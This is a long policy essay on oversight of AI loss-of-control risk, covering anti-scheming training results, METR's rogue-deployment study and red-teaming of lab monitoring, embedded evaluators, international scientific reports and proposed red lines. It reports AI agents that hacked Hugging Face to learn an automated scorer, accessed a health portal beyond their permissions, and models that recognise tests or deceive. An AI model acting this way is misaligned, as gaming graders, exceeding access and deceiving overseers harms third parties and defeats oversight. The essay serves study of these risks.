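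The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 per cent to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. These roughly thirtyfold drops occurred on unfamiliar tasks, where a model that had only memorised the right answers to its training tasks wouldn't have improved so much. The tests gave o3 unusually strong reasons to deceive, so its remaining rate of 0.4 per cent isn't an estimate of how often it would deceive a customer.

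However, the models often recognised the tests, writing in their reasoning that someone was probably evaluating their alignment. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself made covert actions rarer, so some of the improvement may have come from models behaving well because they thought they were being watched. The researchers couldn't work out how much. They also didn't test the hardest case, a model that already has hidden goals and pretends to accept the training.

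Later joint work, summarised in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), found that models can increasingly favour what a grader wants over what the user asked for as reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. The July attack fits this pattern, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked.

Apollo couldn't have done the 2025 study alone, since only OpenAI could retrain o3. But a company that tests its own model has an interest in a good result, and Apollo, as an outside group, helped show why the good result might be misleading.

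### Could agents run without anyone's permission?

METR has focused more on what models could do if they worked against their developers. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the autonomous abilities of particular models, from March 2023 to September 2026. Developers cooperated on 12 of them. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download these models, so METR didn't need permission.

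Developers who cooperated with evaluators didn't always give them much access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* describes the early tests as informal pilots. It also quotes a caveat that ARC would have to test the final version of GPT-4 and do its own further training on it before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky abilities.

METR had much deeper access in February and March 2026, when it assessed whether internal agents at four leading developers could start a "rogue deployment". It studied each company as a whole instead of testing one model before its release. METR organised the evidence like a criminal investigation:

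- *Means:* what harmful actions could the agents carry out? METR tested the models the companies had shared, as well as public ones.
- *Motive:* might the agents attempt such actions?
- *Opportunity:* would an attempt succeed despite the company's safeguards? Here METR could draw on an exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

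METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but not a robust one. This is a judgement about what was possible, and METR based it partly on information that the companies chose to share. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risk to date, which may be true, but there were few others to compare it with.

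METR published its findings on May 19, less than two months before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had started the attacking agents itself, so they weren't quite a rogue deployment, but METR's warning that the risk would soon grow was about right. The warning evidently didn't make OpenAI's incident team more alert, even though OpenAI had taken part in the study.

METR's attacks on monitoring systems are more immediately useful because they give a developer specific faults to fix. In October 2026, METR reported a second such exercise, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring and again found new weaknesses.

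METR has also examined how much AI speeds up AI research at Anthropic. Its main estimate, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

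### Evaluators inside the companies

Most of this work consisted of separate projects, and evaluators negotiated access for each one. But in September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on September 12.

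Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the best argument for this change. Outside testers traditionally examined the final version of a model shortly before its release. The Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so such a test couldn't have caught it. Testing a finished model also reveals little about whether the company's monitors cover all its agents or how its staff respond to an alarm.

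Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that METR's access had begun. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers.

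Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a non-profit, is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risk, which mostly concerns misuse. SecureBio needs approval to publish. Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is working on areas that include whether models behave as intended. Anthropic has also held early talks with Hugging Face.

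OpenAI took two months to announce its evaluators. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab, and Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it will examine | Notable limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly subvert their developer in training, tests or internal use, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff they may talk to |
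| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Not all of OpenAI's evaluators had started by early December. Transluce's six weeks of work were only due to begin that month and will run into January, and Apollo's four months will last well into 2027. In mid-November, OpenAI still had only a preliminary agreement with METR for a second assessment.

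### Do the companies still control the inquiry?

These arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who exposed the German wiki, objects that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she also argues that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing".

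The July attack is an example of what she means. One of its most revealing warning signs was a message board that some OpenAI staff had seen and others hadn't heard of. An evaluator who could read only test results and approved documents might have missed the board too.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees. This is a fair defence of starting with a pilot, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised employee-like access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes credible investigations that OpenAI wasn't forced to accept, but says they don't fulfil the pledge.

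According to Reuters, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before publication, one of the principles it released in September. A short delay is normal in security research, where an early announcement can help attackers.

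The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Most of the agents in the July attack ran on such a model, so if Transluce found the same tendencies in an internal-only successor, it couldn't publish that result. It would have to rely on the committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that will receive its full findings.

Apollo faces a different restriction. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. But it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unflattering. Transluce will also publish a record of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. These disclosures can't replace missing evidence, but they let readers see what the evaluators couldn't check.

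METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it free access to their models. In August METR reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, so it depends less on a developer's goodwill than a small contractor would. Transluce also isn't taking payment from OpenAI.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for its work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a lab while doing other significant business with it. By that standard, Accenture shouldn't be an embedded evaluator at Anthropic.

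The field is small, and researchers move between AI developers and outside organisations. Christiano, whose organisation gave rise to METR, now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Mikita Balesni worked on the anti-scheming study at Apollo and later joined OpenAI, which fired him and two other safety employees in October. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni and a colleague, Tomek Korbak, believe the company dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI says they violated its policies on sensitive information.

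Outsiders cannot settle that dispute from the public statements. Even if OpenAI is right, the firings could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators, and Balesni says former colleagues are already afraid to speak.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority at will, and its people are too close socially to the labs. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with comparable ties would generally have to withdraw from an audit.

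He is right about authority. Amodei compared the new evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank supervisor doesn't leave when the bank asks. The record is more mixed on whether METR would hold back an unwelcome conclusion. Its finding on the early warning threshold went further than Anthropic's own report. But Anthropic had been warning publicly about faster AI research for months, so the finding was less embarrassing than evidence that an alarm had been neglected would have been.

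The terms of METR's reviews have at least improved. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their whole review, which they based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and they say its comments changed none of their conclusions. The six METR employees now inside the company no longer face such a veto, although Anthropic can still end the arrangement and no law prevents it from doing so.

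METR has responded to such criticism by asking for better rules. A day before Anthropic's announcement, it proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about both redactions and limits on access. Apollo Research is similarly cautious about its own role. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

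### When the outside tester makes the mistake

Independent evaluators can also be careless. Irregular, a private contractor that tests models' hacking skill, misconfigured some of its tests. Models could reach the open internet from environments that should have been sealed off, which led to breaches of real organisations. Developers choose their contractors and provide the models, so they remain responsible for checking that the test environment is closed.

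Non-profits can have security problems too. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The consequences of a breach could be much worse if an evaluator held an unreleased model with its safety filters off.

Embedding evaluators at the developer reduces this danger, because they use the developer's machines and don't need a secure laboratory of their own. It also gives the company they are examining control over their tools and working conditions. That seems a reasonable trade for METR at Anthropic, since METR can publish its conclusions without approval. Transluce depends on OpenAI in the same way but isn't free to publish what it learns about the internal models.

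## International scientific assessments of loss of control

METR, AISI and the developers have published their findings on loss of control across dozens of papers, and few officials have the time or training to compare them. Several international groups of scientists now make those comparisons for officials. These groups can't order developers to do anything, so their work protects people only if someone else acts on it.

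### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the EU and the OECD (an economic organisation of mostly wealthy countries) each nominated one member of an advisory panel.

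The experts had full discretion over the content. A government could have its nominee argue against a passage but couldn't delete it. Governments have more power over the UN's climate reports, whose summaries for policymakers they approve line by line.

Companies don't nominate anyone to the panel, though industry takes part in other ways. The Australian government's page on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names four civil society and industry contributors from Australia, none of which is a frontier developer. The large developers probably have more influence through the test results they publish, which the experts must interpret.

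The report makes no specific policy recommendations. The experts can conclude that a safeguard is unreliable, but they leave governments to decide whether to require a better one. This makes it easier for countries that disagree about regulation to accept the same account of the evidence, but it also lets a government welcome the report without acting on its findings.

### How the account of loss of control changed

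An interim report came out in May 2024. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | Systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible |
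| Current models | Far from having the necessary abilities, with modest progress since May 2024 | Still lack the abilities, but are improving in areas such as autonomous operation |
| Expert opinion on likelihood | Ranges from implausible to likely | Varies widely |

The 2026 definition is slightly broader than the 2025 one. Suppose an agent has copied itself into thousands of company networks, and engineers can remove it only by shutting down all those networks for a month. The engineers have a clear path to regaining control, so the case arguably falls outside the 2025 definition, but the cost of the shutdown brings it within the 2026 one. The summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* keeps the older phrase, "no clear path", so someone who reads only the summary will see only the narrower definition.

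This difference matters for emergency planning, because a plan for regaining control is useful only if control can be regained. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the new definition and builds its framework on the distinction between "extremely costly" and "impossible". It also points out that permanent loss of control wouldn't always mean extinction, since people might survive but no longer have any say in their world.

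According to the 2025 edition, loss of control would require a model both to have abilities that let it undermine human control and to use them, either because someone designed it to or because a technical problem led to unintended behaviour. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the 2026 edition, lists these abilities as evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown.

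Sceptics can doubt either requirement, expecting that models will never be capable enough to escape or that very capable models will never try. This may be why expert opinion barely converged between the editions even though the evidence improved. Tests on current models can't settle a dispute about what much stronger ones will do. Some experts think even a modest likelihood justifies attention because the harm would be so severe, and the 2025 edition adds that managing the risk could take substantial preparation.

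By February 2026, part of the concern had moved from what models could do to whether tests would reveal it. Models more often distinguished tests from real use and found loopholes in evaluations, so developers could release a model without noticing a dangerous ability.

The attack on Hugging Face five months later was consistent with the finding that current models couldn't cause loss of control as the report defines it. Hugging Face cut the agents off, and OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any time. The attack also supported the warning about loopholes, since the agents attacked mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked.

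### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. The 40 experts, from 37 countries, serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. No AI developer is among the panel's donors, which are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. The panel may examine only civilian AI, so it can't assess the risk of losing control of a military system.

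The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its first report on July 1, about three months after its first meeting. The panel is blunter about loss of control than the International AI Safety Report. It finds no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions, and considers current oversight unable to manage the growing risk of losing control of them. Its main concerns include models that pursue hidden goals, recognise tests or only pretend to accept their training.

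The panel also warns that adding a human reviewer at the end of a process, or at every step, doesn't necessarily improve the result. It would rather people focus on decisions that involve great uncertainty or ethical judgement, or that nobody can yet check automatically. It notes that human oversight is not yet a measurable requirement, with set expectations for when someone must step in and whether they can undo an agent's actions.

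Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, told reporters that it included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This makes the report hard to dismiss as one faction's opinion, but new or disputed results may have to wait for the next edition. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading models can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow roughly three- to eightfold between annual reports.

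The panel can publish shorter briefs in between. The topics it has named so far include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance measures, but not loss of control.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a mandate to inform policy without prescribing it, but its first report comes close to prescribing it. The panel writes that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that rules on liability and incident reporting need to account for who controls the agents. The panel, itself a UN body, also calls a UN-based platform a promising place for governments, developers and scientists to talk. Its next annual report is due in time for a UN meeting in May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page.

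### Research priorities from Singapore

The Singapore Consensus lists what scientists should try to find out next. Its first edition appeared in May 2025, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) followed in July 2026. The new edition's risk assessment chapter has separate sections on loss of control and on secure infrastructure for evaluations. The section on secure infrastructure was timely because, also in July, OpenAI's agents broke out of one test and AISI's agents attacked strangers during another.

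A shared list could help funders choose projects and avoid paying for the same work twice. But it's hard to show that a funder chose a project because of the list.

### A warning with authors from the companies

On September 28, 2026, company scientists and independent researchers published a joint paper on AI systems that do AI research. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reports that the paper came from a University of Cambridge programme and had more than 20 authors. They include Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Dawn Song of both the University of California, Berkeley and Meta. All of them wrote in a personal capacity.

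GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from a research institute, sets out the argument:

1. Only a few thousand people now do research on the most advanced AI.
2. A company can copy an AI system and run many copies at once, so full automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers.
3. These systems would help to build better successors, which would make the research workforce more productive still.
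4. If this cycle outpaces the obstacles, years of progress could take months or less.

The argument is that people might have little or no oversight of research at that speed, so a system that nobody had properly examined could permanently escape human control.

The fourth step is the most doubtful. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the researchers themselves list limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns from research as possible obstacles. Much of the evidence for rapid automation comes from AI companies. Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal research and development in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

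That figure measures how much of the work AI does, not how fast models improve. A company could automate a quarter of its research and still have to wait for chips. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI compiles from roughly 40 benchmarks, is more relevant to the fourth step. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the best models' scores have risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as they did before, but that is still much slower than making years of progress in months.

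Unlike the two official assessments, the paper recommends policy. Under its proposals, governments would place auditors inside the companies and make companies report how much of their research is automated. They would also prepare ways to shut down dangerous experiments, require isolated computer networks for AI research and limit how fast capabilities grow. The paper also calls for emergency plans for loss of control.

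The contributors from AI companies know things about automated research that outsiders can't see, and they are asking for rules that would restrict their own employers. A critic could call this regulatory capture, as David Sacks did with Amodei's plan. That criticism is a reason to examine each proposal, but it doesn't make the risk less likely.

Signing didn't commit the authors' employers to anything. Seven weeks after Pachocki signed a call for embedded auditors, OpenAI announced evaluators with much less access than an employee has.

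### From reports to rules

California has the best-documented case of a scientific report leading to a law on loss of control. *The Loss of Control Playbook* links SB 53's reference to loss of control to an earlier one in the report by Governor Newsom's expert group. Senator Wiener's announcement that he was rebuilding the bill around the group's recommendations is much stronger evidence of the connection than similar wording alone.

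The experts' report helped to get the subject into the statute, but legislators decided how strong the law would be. They narrowed the reporting duty so far that, in the state's view, it didn't cover the breach of Hugging Face. The report was also written for one state and wasn't an international assessment.

The International AI Safety Report also informs the UN's work through the UN panel. The panel cites the 2026 edition when it says that governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late, and that without independent testing the public largely has to rely on developers' goodwill. The panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting. According to The National, all 193 member states received the first report before the Dialogue opened in Geneva on July 6. Governments therefore receive the findings officially but are not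 required to act on them.

The link to the EU's Code of Practice is weaker. Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report and helped write the Code's safety chapter, which came out six months after the report's 2025 edition. But *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* compares the two documents' definitions of loss of control, which differ considerably. Unlike the report's definition, the Code's also covers a loss of control that people could soon reverse. The Code's drafters may have used the report's evidence, but they didn't adopt its threshold.

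Timing and similar ideas also don't prove that one document influenced another. The California report that Newsom released in November 2026 makes proposals on automated AI research similar to those in the September paper, and state officials had time to read the paper. But Amodei had already called for limits on using new models to build the next ones, so California may have got the idea elsewhere.

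### Whether a summary of evidence restrains anyone

The events of July 2026 support the objection that these reports restrain nobody. The first Global Dialogue ended on July 7, the day OpenAI resumed the hacking tests that led to the breach. Another general warning would probably have made no difference, because OpenAI had already received specific warnings from its staff and monitoring tools and had let the tests continue.

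Taking part in an assessment didn't protect Australia either. Liming Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, represented the country on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. The government still learned from OpenAI, about three months late, that agents had accessed its Medicare portal. Officials can learn from a survey of the evidence that agents sometimes exceed their permissions, but they can't rely on it to detect individual incidents as they happen.

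Assessments are more useful to governments when they are writing rules. The UN panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Their officials can at least learn from a free summary which failures a reporting law should cover, and California's experts provided that kind of help. An assessment is an indirect safeguard, and a weak one unless a legislature or regulator acts on it.

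The UN panel's evidence comes only partly from AI developers. The panel cites papers mainly by researchers outside the leading companies to support its claims that models can deceive people, recognise tests and deliberately underperform. But those papers date from 2024 and 2025, so they describe older models. The panel relies heavily on Anthropic for evidence about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. Governments therefore often can't get evidence that is both fairly independent and very recent. To remedy this, the panel favours standardised testing by third parties, as in the pharmaceutical and aircraft industries.

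The three documents also overlap in people and sources, so a government that treats them as separate opinions will overestimate how many groups have reached the same view independently. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and signed the September paper, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly. The conclusions still aren't his alone, since more than 100 experts contributed to the International AI Safety Report and 40 panel members produced the UN report.

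## Government red lines and agreements between states

Scientific assessments leave governments to decide what AI systems must never do. Campaigners and diplomats use the term *red line* for a behaviour or use of AI that people rule out in advance, whatever its benefits. Scientists, companies and heads of state have proposed or accepted several red lines since 2024, but no agreement between states yet stops a developer from building or running a system that escapes human control.

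### What a red line has to specify

A usable red line against loss of control needs three parts:

- a *behaviour*, such as self-replication, evading shutdown or deceiving overseers
- a *test* that detects when a system has crossed the line
- a *consequence*, such as a halt to training, a ban on sale or a fine

An agreement between governments that no AI system may copy itself without permission could ban either the act or the ability. Officials would check for the act by monitoring systems, so they would learn of a violation only once a copy exists. They could check for the ability by testing a model before release, for example with AISI's self-replication tasks, but they would have to choose a failing score. A strict limit might stop models that have never tried to copy themselves, while a loose one could let through a model that was about to escape.

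Evading shutdown is simpler to describe, but a model that recognises a test can obey the order to stop and then resist shutdown in real use. Deception is the hardest behaviour to test for, because a model that deceives its overseers well enough will pass the test.

### The Beijing statement

In March 2024, scientists from China, the United States and other countries agreed on five red lines at a meeting in Beijing, part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) series. The table paraphrases the lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and adds a question a regulator would have to settle for each.

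| Subject | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Open question |
|---|---|---|
| Replication and improvement | Copy or improve itself, or create systems at least as able, without explicit human approval and help | Does approving a research project also approve every model it produces? |
| Power seeking | Unduly increase its own power and influence | What is "unduly"? |
| Weapons | Substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction | How much help is substantial? |
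| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks by itself that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How large must the loss be? |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross another line | How often is "consistently"? |

The weapons line mainly concerns misuse, but the other four concern loss of control. The deception line is the best designed because it prohibits the deception that would make tests of the other lines worthless. It is also broader than the deception clause in California's SB 53, since it covers misleading a regulator and doesn't require proof that a catastrophe has become more likely.

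The statement covers all three parts of a red line, at least in outline. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines, using rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Governments would register large training runs and the most capable models. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to global markets, so weak regulation would hurt its own developers.

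The burden of proof could be very hard to meet. More than two years later, the UN scientific panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow their instructions. Regulators who insisted on a guarantee would probably have to refuse every frontier model. They could accept test results instead, but models often recognise when they are being tested.

The scientists had no power to impose their proposal. FAR.AI, a research organisation, reports in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that they presented it to senior Chinese officials on the second day of the meeting, and that the officials "expressed enthusiasm".

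### The Seoul promises and the nuclear statement

Governments took up a weaker form of the idea two months later, at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. They promised to work on common thresholds for severe risks, and leading AI companies promised to set their own. The companies' pledge, which the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* campaign quotes, covers risks that would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated".

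Those three words make the pledge conditional. A company may build a model that passes its threshold if it considers its safeguards adequate, so it hasn't ruled out anything unconditionally. OpenAI's framework, for example, calls for halting further development of models with a critical level of hacking ability, but only until the company has specified strong enough safeguards. Companies also choose which dangerous abilities to test for, run the tests and decide whether to stop.

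Anthropic and OpenAI had published safety frameworks in 2023, so the summit didn't give them the idea, though it may have persuaded some of the companies that published theirs later. Evidence that governments did their part is harder to find. In 2026, the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* wrote that someone still needed to harmonise and strengthen the companies' different definitions of a critical capability.

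A much more specific agreement followed in November 2024, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden publicly agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* by MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The agreement limits how people use AI. It would reduce the harm from a loss of control, because a misaligned system can't launch missiles if nobody has given it that authority.

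The agreement defines the behaviour clearly enough, but it is weak on verification and enforcement. Neither country can easily inspect the other's nuclear command systems, so each has to take the other's word. If one side cheated, the other could protest or respond in kind. The agreement also covers only what governments do with their weapons, so it places no obligations on a company whose agent escapes from a test.

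### A deadline of December 2026

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which appeared in September 2025 at the opening of the UN General Assembly's annual session, asked governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. By July 2026 it had more than 300 prominent supporters, including OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's chief information security officer, who signed as individuals. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, signed as an organisation.

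The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line, because its organisers want scientists and diplomats to work out the wording. Their examples include a ban on systems that can replicate or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation, and the "termination principle", a ban on developing systems that people can't immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control of them. They suggest enforcing red lines through a treaty, national licensing and audits, and an international inspection body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

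Their timetable was less ambitious than their main demand. They hoped that by the end of 2026, either a General Assembly resolution would invite negotiations or a group of willing countries would start talks on a treaty. Even if they had succeeded, governments would only have agreed to start negotiating.

As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of either step. The campaign had held six workshops in five countries and dealt with diplomats from more than twenty. Participants at every workshop named loss of control among the unacceptable risks, which suggests they could agree on what to worry about. Agreeing on a failing score or a penalty is much harder, and no government had agreed to either.

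The UN Security Council can adopt resolutions that bind every member state. France, which held the Council's presidency in September, planned an emergency session on AI for heads of state and government, Common Dreams reported beforehand. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei briefed the Council on September 23, according to the Associated Press. The briefing raised the danger with the most powerful states but imposed no obligations on anyone. Either the United States or China could veto a binding resolution.

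### Washington and Beijing

President Trump didn't seem likely to give that consent. In September he wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. But later that month he and Xi agreed to begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

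They also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. InfoCom points out that the White House didn't say when it would start, which incidents would count, or what information the two sides would share. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

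Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger was an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The breach of Hugging Face would be the kind of unauthorised access Triolo described, but it might well not be harmful enough to trigger a warning under Chan's description.

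Triolo also pointed out that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. California officials said their law didn't require a report on Hugging Face, so Washington might not have had anything to pass on to Beijing. Australia, whose health portal OpenAI's agents accessed, isn't part of the arrangement.

On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a wider purpose in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), saying he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That could eventually help with the second part of a red line, because two governments can't enforce a shared limit if their tests give different results.

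Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, but it isn't clear from accounts of that day whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned that rules could hamper innovation, while Xi called for keeping the technology under human control.

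The next day Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI, but his wording in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* leaves the scope uncertain. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then said AI shouldn't act autonomously in "major military actions". The first version would require a person to approve a drone's choice of target, while the second might let the drone select its own target as long as a person had launched the operation.

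The Chinese account is vaguer still. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, but quotes no military commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement extends the 2024 nuclear statement to other weapons, but its wording is less precise, and it has no known test of compliance or consequence for a breach.

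Also on November 20, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a significant change from his earlier position but reports no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Trump hasn't named any behaviour that the guardrails would forbid. His statement may not contradict what he had said in Shenzhen the day before, since a president can oppose global rules and still want a private deal with his main rival.

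### Britain's "Manchester Compact"

Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants agreement among a much larger group of countries, the G20 major economies, which Britain will lead in 2027. On November 30, 2026, he told a parliamentary committee that humans must keep control of AI and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the group. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) dates the Manchester summit to November 27–28, 2027, almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline.

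Burnham was responding partly to a letter from AISI, which he read from at the hearing. AISI believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the four guardrails he proposed:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
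- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Calling this list a "line in the sand" overstates it. "AI does what we want" is an aim that every developer could endorse while disagreeing about which failures should halt a model. The guardrails also contain no penalty. They are more promising as a test, because Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, and AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. If those standards specify how to measure whether a model evades shutdown, countries will have a concrete proposal to accept or reject.

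At the hearing, the MP Liam Byrne asked whether the companies would cooperate with the plan, complaining that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham replied that people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Their support should help him, but the compact is easy to support because it doesn't yet forbid anything.

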